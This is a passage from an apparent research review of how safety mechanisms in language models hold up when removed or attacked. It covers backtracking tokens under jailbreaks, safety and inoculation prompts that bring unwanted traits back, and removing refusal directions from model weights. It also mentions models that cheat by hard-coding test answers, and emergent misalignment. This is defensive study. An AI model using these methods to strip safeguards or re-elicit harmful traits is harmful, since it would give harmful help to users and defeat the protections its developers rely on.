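The models that had only the supervised stage come closer to having the mechanism switched off under three of the four attacks. They reset in at most 7% of replies under AutoDAN and GCG and in 1.5% under the adaptive attack, but still in more than half under prefilling. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against Llama with backtracking training (74.0%) than against its baseline (68.0%). If it used 200 prompts, as AutoDAN and GCG did, a 95% interval for this six-point difference runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the difference could easily be chance. AutoDAN and GCG had success rates about five points lower against Llama with backtracking training than against the baseline. This stage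 of training doesn't seem to have made the models generally easier to attack, but the models that reset half the time had further training.

All these tests assumed an attacker who knows the weights but must use the provider's service, where users cannot type the reset token or change its probability. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial chatbot. The provider can still suppress the token, for instance to save time, and so can anyone running a downloaded copy. Someone with a copy could also suppress the token and attack the model at the same time, a combination nobody tested.

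### Replacing a passage instead of starting again

Deleting a whole reply is wasteful when only one sentence is bad. *BSAFE* ("Backtracking for Safety"; Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to go back only as far as the harmful passage. The model produces a backtrack token, copies out the passage, produces a replace token, writes a safe substitute and carries on. Separate tokens can cover separate policies, such as racism or medical advice, and an operator can make each one more or less likely or opt out of it. Switching off part of the mechanism is therefore an intended use. A medical researcher, for example, might turn off the medical token.

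The training teaches the model to repeat a harmful passage after a backtrack token, so that the software can identify what to remove. As in the original method, the training doesn't teach the model to write the passage in the first place. Without the token, nothing prompts the model to repeat the passage, but if the token appears and the software fails to process it, the user could see the passage twice.

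Sel and colleagues tested the method on 100 examples in which the reply had already begun to turn harmful. Attacks on Gemma 2 9B succeeded 9% of the time with the new method, 45% with a resetting method and 52% on the ordinary instruction-tuned model. They report no results with the tokens switched off, and they too assumed that attackers can't alter the tokens' probabilities. The instruction-tuned model lacked the same additional training, so it is not a matched baseline either. The 9% shows how well the mechanism works but doesn't measure the fallback gap.

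They did examine how a model can lose the mechanism through further training on harmful examples. Their remedy keeps the probabilities of the backtracking tokens close to their original values wherever the model would have been likely to use those tokens. After a model was trained on 100 harmful examples, attacks using a standard set of 300 prompts succeeded 7.7% of the time with this remedy and 80.3% of the time with an earlier one that protects only the first few tokens of a reply. The remedy helps a provider that lets customers train its models, but not when an attacker has the weights and chooses the training method.

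### A complete switch-off test

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplified the mechanism further by having the model output the number of tokens to delete instead of copying the harmful passage. They also added reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores each finished reply. A reply earns +1 if it contains no violation, or if the model retracts the violation and corrects it well. It earns −1 if the model makes no attempt to retract a violation, −0.5 if the model retracts needlessly, and −0.2 if the correction fails.

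This scoring creates the incentive that the earlier preference pairs avoided. Suppose the model commits a violation with probability p and corrects it with probability c, and that it misses the rest entirely. Leaving needless retractions aside, its average score is

(1 − p) + p·c − p·(1 − c) = 1 − 2p(1 − c).

If the model can't correct itself, c is 0 and each percentage point of violations carries a penalty of 0.02. If it corrects 95% of its violations, the penalty falls to 0.001. So the better the model gets at retracting unsafe text, the less the scoring penalises it for writing it. But Sel and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to also make the model less likely to write unsafe text in the first place.

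They then blocked every backtracking token, a more complete test than lowering one token's score. The results below are for harmful requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned only | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22% |
| Backtracking, all tokens available | 1% |
| Backtracking, blocked only in the middle of a reply | 7% |
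| Backtracking, blocked completely | 18% |

The baseline figures match those for the study's smallest Llama 3 model, which has 1 billion parameters. The fallback gap relative to reinforcement learning without backtracking is −4 points, so the switched-off model again looks slightly safer than one without the mechanism. But blocking the tokens removed most of the protection, erasing 17 of the 21 points by which the method had improved on that baseline. In the 2024 experiment, suppression removed only about 1.5 of 3.7 points. The later method appears to depend much more on its tokens, although the two tests used different models, prompts and degrees of suppression.

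The four-point difference is also uncertain, because Sel and colleagues give whole percentages without the number of prompts. Distinguishing 18% from 22% at the usual 95% level would take about 770 prompts per model. With 100 prompts each, the interval would run from about −15 to +7 points, so the model with its mechanism switched off could still be noticeably worse. The requests in this test were harmful but had no added attack. When an attack placed harmful text in the middle of a reply, it succeeded 3% to 7% of the time across all the models with the mechanism working, compared with 61% to 72% with reinforcement learning alone. There is no result for that attack with the tokens blocked.

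### Designs with less to lose

Even when resets work, a model trained to backtrack isn't always safer than a baseline. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the 2024 method to train an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. On plainly harmful requests, 84.4% of the backtracking model's answers were safe, compared with 96.8% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On disguised requests, the backtracking model did better, with 78.5% of its answers safe compared with 68.9%. The models also differed in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset token, but it does show that a weak baseline can make a retraction mechanism look better than it is.

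Their own method trains the model to recover in ordinary words instead of with a special token, so an operator has no single token to block. During training, they insert flawed reasoning at the start of the model's thinking and reward the model for reaching a good answer anyway. The update skips the inserted text, so the model is not directly rewarded for producing flawed reasoning. On the same plainly harmful requests, 99.7% of the model's answers were safe.

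Another design also uses a special token but tries to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark harmful text with a flag that the provider's software can detect. Two further terms in the training loss penalise changes from the original model, one on harmless conversations and the other on the text that follows a flag. If the penalties work, a model whose flag is ignored should behave much like the original. Neither penalty directly covers a harmful reply in which someone has blocked the flag, so similar behaviour is expected there but not guaranteed. Xhonneux and colleagues don't recommend the method where attackers have the weights, since a harmful reply is just as usable with a flag on it.

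In one experiment, the training was stored in a LoRA module, a small set of additional weights kept apart from the originals. Removing the module restores exactly the model it was attached to, so the module is a separable layer with a fallback gap of zero. The gap is zero only when the whole module is removed, because someone who blocks the flag but leaves the module in place is still running the changed model.

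## Training that ties safe behaviour to a removable prompt

A developer who adds a safety prompt to a finished model can restore the original model by removing the prompt. If the developer also trains the model with the prompt in place, removing it no longer does this, and the model may have learned to behave safely only when the prompt is present. That earns the same training score as learning to behave safely in general, so the difference appears only when the prompt is missing.

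### Two contexts and one training score

Suppose the log-odds of a safe reply to a harmful request are a + b·z, where z is 1 with the safety prompt and 0 without it. The term a is the model's general tendency to reply safely, and b is the extra effect of the prompt. Before training, the model replies unsafely 15% of the time without the prompt and 8% of the time with it. The developer trains the model only with the prompt, until the unsafe rate with the prompt is 1%. This determines a + b, but not a or b separately.

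| | a | b | Unsafe with prompt | Unsafe without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.73 | 0.71 | 8% | 15% |
| After: only a changed | 3.89 | 0.71 | 1% | 2% |
| After: only b changed | 1.73 | 2.86 | 1% | 15% |
| After: b rose while a fell | 1.39 | 3.21 | 1% | 20% |

If the training score is the share of safe replies with the prompt present, it rises from 92% to 99% in all three cases. A developer who looks only at that score can't tell the cases apart.

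Some of the safety gained in training would normally carry over when the prompt is removed. In this example, plain gradient descent would raise a and b by equal amounts, giving an unsafe rate of about 6% without the prompt. Less carries over if the prompt strongly affects the model's internal activity. With z equal to 3 instead of 1, and the same starting rates, a receives a tenth of the change and the unsafe rate without the prompt falls only to about 12%. The result in the last row of the table requires something that lowers a. Rewards for answering harmless requests might do this by making the model more willing to answer anything, while the prompt keeps its replies safe during training.

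### VibeThinker with and without its safety prompt

Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B with a safety prompt so that it would produce some safe replies to reward. Without the prompt, the model might give only unsafe replies to difficult requests. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. For harmful requests, three-quarters of the score depended on the final answer and one-quarter on the visible reasoning. For harmless requests, the score measured helpfulness.

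They compared two ways of using these scores. In GRPO, the model writes eight replies to each request, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. A penalty limits how far the model's outputs drift from the original's. Their own method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, which need no gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores them all, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. The update is

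θ_new = θ + α·g − α·λ·(θ − θ_start),

where θ stands for the weights, g is the direction that the scores favour, and α is the step size. The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values with strength λ.

The GRPO run had the highest mean training reward, 0.855, compared with 0.793 and 0.784 for two runs with evolution strategies. But in the test described earlier, on 200 harmful requests without the prompt, its unsafe rate was 15.2%, not clearly different from the 15.4% before training (the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.9 to +1.6 points). The unsafe rate for ESPG was 9.9%.

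This looks like the third row of the table, where only b changed, but the experiment can't confirm it. Latif and colleagues measured behaviour with the prompt present on a separate set of 40 requests, using different text-generation settings. The GRPO model may have learned something that depends on the prompt, or something that doesn't extend to new requests at all. To tell which, researchers would need to test the same model on the same 200 requests with the prompt restored.

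The comparison also doesn't show that ESPG is the better optimiser. GRPO trained on 1,000 requests, 800 of them harmful, while ESPG trained on 30, half of them harmful, so their mean rewards aren't on the same scale. ESPG also drew 90,000 training responses to GRPO's 19,200, and the judge scored each request about 3,000 times for ESPG but only about 19 times for GRPO. Each method had a single run. A much cleaner comparison is with a run identical to ESPG except that λ was zero. That run reached 13.8%, so the pull towards the starting weights was worth about 3.8 points (interval 1.6 to 6.1).

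It is still unknown whether the safety prompt itself helped. Latif and colleagues report one run without it, but only for the first 50 steps, when its unsafe rate varied between 16.3% and 21.4%. The models in the main test came from step 150. ESPG's result shows only that safe behaviour learned with a prompt can persist when the prompt is removed.

An older method, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", does the reverse. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proposed it in 2024. The developer fine-tunes a model without a safety prompt, then adds one at deployment. If fine-tuning damages safety mainly in the context where it took place, adding the prompt moves the model into a context with less damage. The prompt is a separable layer, so its fallback gap is zero, although the fine-tuned model may be less safe than the original model.

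### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting also uses a prompt during training and leaves it out when the model is in use, but this prompt asks for bad behaviour. Two groups published the idea in October 2025. When training data teaches something useful together with something unwanted, the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training examples.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. A model trained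 with an instruction that asked for this kind of cheating cheated less, and wrote correct programs more often, than one trained without it. In this setting, every inoculation prompt they tried also did better than Pure Tuning, Safe Testing.

The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to correct. The two-context example can express this, with a now standing for the general tendency to show the unwanted trait. Training on an example of the trait reduces −log σ(a + b), where σ turns log-odds into a probability, and the push on a is

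1 − σ(a + b).

The push that training gives the model towards a trait is one minus the probability that the model would show the trait anyway. If that probability is 2%, the push is 0.98. If the inoculation prompt raises it to 90%, the push is only 0.10, and training changes the model's general tendency to show the trait much less.

Two findings support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out the trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The pattern did not hold in a fifth setting, where the untrained model ignored the instructions. Tan and colleagues taught a model an invented association between a name and a habit, and found that an inoculation prompt that depended on the association worked only after the model had learned it.

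Part of inoculation prompting's apparent success may come from testing models in a context that differs from training, if the model learns to show the unwanted trait only in the context where it learned it. Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can have this effect, and that it can weaken the wanted trait too. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next loosens the link between the traits and the prompt, which brings back more of the wanted trait but also more of the unwanted one.

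That explanation can't be complete, because irrelevant instructions worked much worse than relevant ones in both 2025 papers. The two accounts are also compatible, since a weaker push leaves the value of a low, and whatever the model does learn can still go into b, where the right prompt will bring it out.

### Whether the trait comes back stronger

An attacker defeats inoculation by adding a prompt that recreates the training context, rather than by removing a prompt as in the safety-prompt case. The fallback gap here is the rate at which the inoculated model shows the trait minus the rate for a model trained on the same data without inoculation, when both receive that added prompt.

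Wichers and colleagues compared inoculated and uninoculated versions of six models, using prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour. Three showed no significant difference, and one, trained on hostile Reddit replies, was less hostile with inoculation. The other two were worse with inoculation, as Qwen 2.5 cheated more on request and a model trained on restaurant reviews relied more on a misleading cue. The inoculated Qwen 2.5 model also complied more often with a standard set of harmful requests, so the damage went beyond the trait named in the prompt. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses.

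*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest increase. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all 90 in a distinctive format. Models trained this way sometimes take on Hitler's persona when a question asks for that format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for their name in the distinctive format with no system prompt, models trained without the inoculation prompt answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, and most of the inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models gave that answer nearly 100% of the time and the others never did.

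The fallback gap under that prompt is therefore almost 100 points. Training probably gave the phrase "unexpected character" a specific meaning that it lacks in an ordinary model. An attacker can also try other prompts. The ordinary models reached 69% with an instruction to be funny when roleplaying. That is well below 100%, so inoculation raised the worst case among the prompts described, and monotonicity fails on this measure. A longer search might find a prompt that takes the ordinary models to 100% too.

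Dubiński and colleagues' result leaves out one of ten inoculated models because the inoculation hadn't worked. Broader misbehaviour also rose much less than the persona did. On unrelated questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt. The ordinary models did so 11% of the time without a system prompt and between 3% and 19% with various ones, so there is no clear sign of an increase.

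The choice of inoculation prompt also strongly affected when the persona returned. With the first prompt, it returned under prompts that merely shared some words with the original, and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the second, which was about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, it returned in 90% of answers under the prompt itself but disappeared when a single descriptive word was missing. A developer who tested only a few variants could easily misjudge when the persona would return.

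The other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues do not compare inoculated models with models trained on the same data without inoculation. One experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also starts to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues had greatly reduced this through inoculation, by training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring it back. They compared the inoculated models with the original GPT-4.1 and with models trained on secure code, neither of which misbehaved. But models trained on the insecure code without inoculation misbehave even without a prompt, so the inoculated models could still be an improvement.

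The same gap affects their tests of milder training conditions, which used deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of that drop appeared even when the reasoning was left blank. These conditions matter because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models, which learn from their own reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues say Anthropic's researchers reported a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment, but this was measured without the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when a similar prompt appears.

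Two other results suggest that the worsening is not general. Dubiński and colleagues note that Joseph Bejjani's experiment with a much smaller Llama model, unlike theirs, did not find the returned trait to be stronger than in an uninoculated model. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that some of that protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present. Inoculation can therefore leave a model worse off when the prompt is present, but it does not always do so, and there are too few direct comparisons to show how often it does.

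### Showing the model both contexts

If a trait stays tied to a prompt because the model never trains with any other, an obvious remedy is to add other prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) do this with a method they call stratified inoculation. They took the few training examples known to be free of the unwanted trait, paired them with varied prompts that don't ask for it, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

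They tested it on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. The table gives the average strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100. "Default" is a standard prompt for a helpful assistant. "Other" is the average over six kinds of prompt that don't request the trait, including some that forbid it. In all three kinds of training, 5% of the distinct examples were clean.

| Unwanted trait | Ordinary, default | Inoculated, default | Stratified, default | Inoculated, other | Stratified, other |
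|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| Capital letters | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 31.1 | 5.2 |
| Poetic style | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 72.9 | 29.7 |

Under the default prompt, inoculation reduced every trait compared with ordinary training, though often not by much. Results under that prompt could also be misleading, since the inoculated model wrote in capitals almost three times as much under the other prompts. The table has no figures for ordinary training under those other prompts, so it can't be used to check directly whether inoculation made the traits worse there. But in all six cases, the inoculated models scored lower under the other prompts than the ordinary models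 did under the default one. It therefore seems unlikely that inoculation increased the traits on average under prompts that don't request them.

After stratified inoculation, other prompts brought out much less of the trait, but a direct request could still revive it. The model trained on capital letters scored 90.6 when given its inoculation prompt again. Replacing some of the bad examples under that prompt with clean ones weakened this response but did not remove it.

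Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to show the trait strongly only when the inoculation prompt came with a password. A provider could delete the password from incoming requests, but the behaviour would remain in the weights, and anyone with both the weights and the password could still trigger it.

### Inoculation adapters

Another approach removes the prompt from training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA module to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second module on the mixed data. Because the first module already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They then discard the first module and keep the second.

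Discarding the module doesn't restore an earlier model, because the remaining module was trained alongside it, so the resulting model needs testing. Riché and colleagues tried prompts that contradicted an inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or came from the same subject area. In three test settings, these prompts brought the unwanted trait back in models trained with inoculation prompts. In models trained with the basic adapter, none of them raised the trait above its level in comparison models that had never learned it.

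Riché and colleagues also used an automated auditor, which held 20 conversations with each of several models and collected the user messages that drew the most harmful replies. On this shared set of messages, the adapter-trained models were not significantly more misaligned than the untuned model. They call this weak evidence, since an auditor can miss things.

For the basic adapter, these comparisons nearly answer whether the trait ends up stronger than it would after ordinary training on the bad examples. A trait that stays at the untuned model's level is very unlikely to exceed the level produced by that training. The comparisons don't answer this question for inoculation prompts, because the main results compare the returning trait with its level in untuned models and models trained on clean data.

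Across nine settings, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved wanted traits less well than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that let training turn the adapter down for some inputs preserved more of the wanted traits, but some of the unwanted behaviour became easier to bring back. Testing with prompts also can't show what would happen if someone with the weights trained and attached a similar adapter, which might recreate the training context more closely than any prompt could.

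### Predicting which prompts bring a trait back

Nobody can try every prompt, and similarity in wording to the inoculation prompt is a poor guide to which ones to try first. A model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" can misbehave when told "You write secure code", although the two sentences have little in common.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked inside the model instead. They recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, just before it began to reply. For each test prompt t they calculated

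s(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the hidden state for question q under prompt t, and μ is the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. A high score means that the prompt puts the model into a state like the one it was in during training.

Kwon and colleagues compared these scores with how often each prompt brought the trait back in two Qwen2.5 models. For emergent misalignment, the rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for a measure of similarity between the prompts' texts. For writing in capitals, it was 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had a weak negative correlation, at −0.24 and −0.19. This fits the view that the trait depends on context, and that the model's internal state defines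 that context more than the words do. The evidence is only correlational, because they didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the trait changed too.

A developer could use the score to rank thousands of candidate prompts with little compute, then test the highest-ranked ones properly. Those tests would still need a comparison model trained on the same data without inoculation. In the smaller Qwen model, misaligned answers rose from 1.2% with an empty prompt to 48.1% with the inoculation prompt, but Kwon and colleagues compared these rates only with the untuned model. They did not test the same prompt on a model trained on the same harmful advice without inoculation.

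## Whether some safety training makes refusal easier to remove

An attacker who has a model's weights can try to remove refusal by editing the model's internals directly, instead of searching for a prompt that gets past it. Safety training affects how a model represents refusal internally, so some kinds of training could leave refusal easier to remove than others. Researchers have found such differences, but in the best-known case of a defence doing worse than ordinary safety training, the difference may be due to chance. Even when refusal is easier to remove, the resulting model isn't necessarily more harmful.

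### The refusal direction

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found that a single direction in each largely controlled whether it refused. Removing that direction makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse and leaves most of its other abilities intact. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this kind of edit raised the average harm score of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 40 harmful requests from 0.09 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1.

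Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 groups of requests that models decline, including harmful requests, ambiguous ones and ones beyond the model's abilities, and found a different direction for each group. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything. Removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The single direction is therefore a fairly good approximation for an attacker who only wants harmful answers.

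How well the edit removes refusal varies between models. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) compared 24 open models and found that the type of safety training and the model's architecture best predicted the edit's success. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer models weren't consistently more resistant.

### Measuring how concentrated refusal is

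If refusal lies mostly along one direction, removing that direction should weaken refusal more than if the signal is spread over several. Researchers can measure how concentrated the signal is. Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers, and the table shows how far each of four harmful requests shifts them from their usual values on harmless requests.

| Harmful request | Shift in model A | Shift in model B |
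|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | (3, −1) | (0, 3) |

The strength of the signal along a direction is the sum of the squared shifts along it. In model A, this sum is 36 for the first number and 2 for the second, so the strongest direction carries 36/38, or 95%, of the signal. In model B, both sums are 18, so no single direction carries more than half of it.

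A related measure, called stable rank, divides the total by the strongest part:

stable rank = (total signal) / (signal along the strongest direction).

The measure of how spread out the signal is comes to about 1.06 for model A and 2 for model B. A value near 1 means that the signal is almost entirely in one direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found values between about 1 and 3 for a small OLMo 2 model. That model's activations contain 2,048 numbers, so the signal could in principle have been spread over far more directions.

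These measures don't directly show how well refusal will survive. Model B keeps half its signal after losing one direction, but that may be too little to make it refuse. The only way to find out is to test whether the edited model still refuses.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is learning, and trains it to behave well anyway. One version disturbs the embeddings of the input. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations deeper inside the model. Both versions try to solve

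min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x, δ) ],

where θ stands for the weights, x is a request, δ is the disturbance and ε limits its size. The loss L is high when the model behaves badly. The inner part looks for the most damaging disturbance within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. Proponents of the latent version hope that it will prepare a model for failures nobody has foreseen, since it doesn't require examples of the inputs that cause them.

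Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested whether this training protects refusal from removal. They compared the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 7B with versions given further adversarial training of each kind. For each model, they computed a refusal direction from its own activations, removed it, and sent the model 520 harmful requests. The table's last two columns give the share of the refusal signal's variance carried by each of its two strongest components.

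| Training | Requests still refused | 95% interval | Strongest component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-level adversarial | 38.08% | 33.91–42.25% | 43.76% | 4.79% |
| Ordinary safety training | 20.38% | 16.91–23.85% | 49.43% | 4.76% |
| Latent adversarial | 16.92% | 13.71–20.13% | about 54% | about 20% |

Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training concentrated the refusal signal, with about 74% of it in two components, compared with 54% for ordinary safety training and 49% for the embedding-level version. They had expected the disturbances it adds during training to scatter the signal.

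The latent version also kept the fewest refusals, but its refusal rate was only 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary safety training, or about 18 requests out of 520. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. The advantage of embedding-level training over both other models is much clearer. Its refusal rate under this attack was about 21 points higher than the latent version's, which is a good reason to prefer it but doesn't show that latent training is worse than no adversarial training.

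Concentration is a plausible but incomplete explanation for these results. The attack removed a single direction, while the most striking change in the latent model was in its second component, which grew from about 5% to 20%. Removing one direction could leave much of that component in place. Ranking the three models by the share in their strongest component does give the right order, but with only three models, many other properties could do the same.

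Abbas and colleagues also applied directions from one model to another. The latent model resisted the other models' directions better than its own, but its direction was the most effective against each of the three models, including the ordinary chat model. A developer who released a version with latent adversarial training could therefore make the ordinary version somewhat easier to attack.

These results come from one small model from 2023, and latent adversarial training has developed since then. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a standard targeted version made the model more robust than training without disturbances, and that versions with more varied disturbances made it substantially more robust still. A set of 64 disturbances chosen to be dissimilar worked as well as the full collection. The earlier method's weakness may therefore come from training against too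 narrow a range of failures.

### Varying how refusals begin

Labunets suggests that refusal becomes concentrated because safety training often uses refusals that begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example then pushes the model towards the same first word, and these similar pushes may add up to one strong direction.

For the first words themselves, stable rank has a simple formula:

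stable rank = 1 / f,

where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first word. If every refusal begins with "I", the stable rank is 1. If half do, it is 2. With 16 equally common first words, it is 16. The signal inside the model spreads out much less than this, because the rest of the model also shapes it.

To test the idea, Labunets trained versions of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Labunets compared the models when each had learned to refuse about 60% of the questions, so that differences in how well they had learned would not skew the result. Models trained with more varied openings had a more spread-out refusal signal and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed one direction. The method would be easy to adopt, but the experiment covered only one small model and an attacker who removes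 only one direction. Labunets thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

Another of his measurements bears more directly on whether further safety training can make refusal easier to remove. OLMo's developers have published a version of the model from each stage of training. The base model, which has had only the initial training on text, refused hardly any of 60 harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, as did every later version. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals much less in the supervised fine-tuned version than in the later ones.

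The refusal signal had a similar stable rank in all the versions that refused, so concentration doesn't explain why the later ones were more vulnerable. Because the stages used different data and different training methods, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, controlled for more of these differences by training three base models on closely matched data with three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal grew gradually across the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods. The training method therefore affects how the refusal signal is distributed across layers, even when the data are nearly the same. However, Nguyen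 and colleagues didn't remove refusal, and a signal can extend over many layers while still lying in one direction.

### A defence that only looked stronger

Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, trained models to make refusal less concentrated. Their method reduces the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, while keeping the model's outputs close to the original's. They then removed directions one at a time until the refusal rate on harmful requests was clearly below 30%. The table shows how many directions this took.

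| Model and search | Original model | Trained to spread refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, narrower search | 4 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, wider search | Not reached within 20 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1 |

When the search covered the whole model, three directions were enough to remove refusal. In the first row, the defence seems to make refusal almost three times as hard to remove, but that search covered only part of the model, and the training appears to have moved refusal towards the part it left out.

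The original model's result in the second row is odd, because a wider search should help an attacker. Each search picks directions one after another, and an early choice that looks good can lead to a worse sequence. An attacker can try both searches and keep the better result, which is 4 directions for the original Llama and 3 for the defended one. The apparent gain then disappears.

Merchan and colleagues also used a stronger, adaptive attack. With one direction removed, the defended model refused more of the 500 harmful requests than the original did (68.0% versus 53.0%). It refused fewer than the original with four directions removed (22.2% versus 31.2%) and with 16 removed (17.6% versus 26.8%).

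This is better evidence than the Llama 2 result that a defence can make refusal easier to remove, because the gap of about nine points is larger than chance differences between answers would usually produce. But Merchan and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and another training run might give a different result. The original model also lacked the further training that the defended model received. They trained matched controls without the spreading step, which needed five directions under the narrower search. However, they don't report the controls' results under the adaptive attack.

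Training a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed worked better. After one pass of this training, the model still refused 60.0% of harmful requests with one direction removed and 75.8% with 16 removed. But before any attack, it also refused 23.8% of harmless requests, compared with 7.8% for the original model.

A model that resists removal of its refusal direction can still be vulnerable to other attacks. The work on training against probes also produced versions of Llama 3 8B that resisted this removal, but a small amount of further training undid their safety, even when all the examples were harmless.

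### Safety pretraining

Safety pretraining changes the text a model first learns from, instead of relying on refusals added afterwards. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in how its developers had prepared the training data. They sent each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after removing a refusal direction.

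| Training data | Effect of removal on refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text (the baseline) | Refusals fell |
| Only text rated safe | Refusals fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Most refusals beforehand, but many lost |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful content | Refusals stayed high, with a small change |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus example refusals | Smaller loss than without the example refusals |
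| All of these together | Most requests still refused, with the smallest change |

The combined recipe held up best, clearly better than the unfiltered baseline, which also lost refusals. Safety pretraining did not leave this model worse off after refusal was removed. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the combination spreads information about safety across more of the model, although they didn't measure how concentrated that information was.

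The large loss in the third row doesn't show that this version ended up worse than the baseline. For example, a version that falls from 45 refusals to 25 loses more than a baseline that falls from 20 to 15, but still refuses ten more requests.

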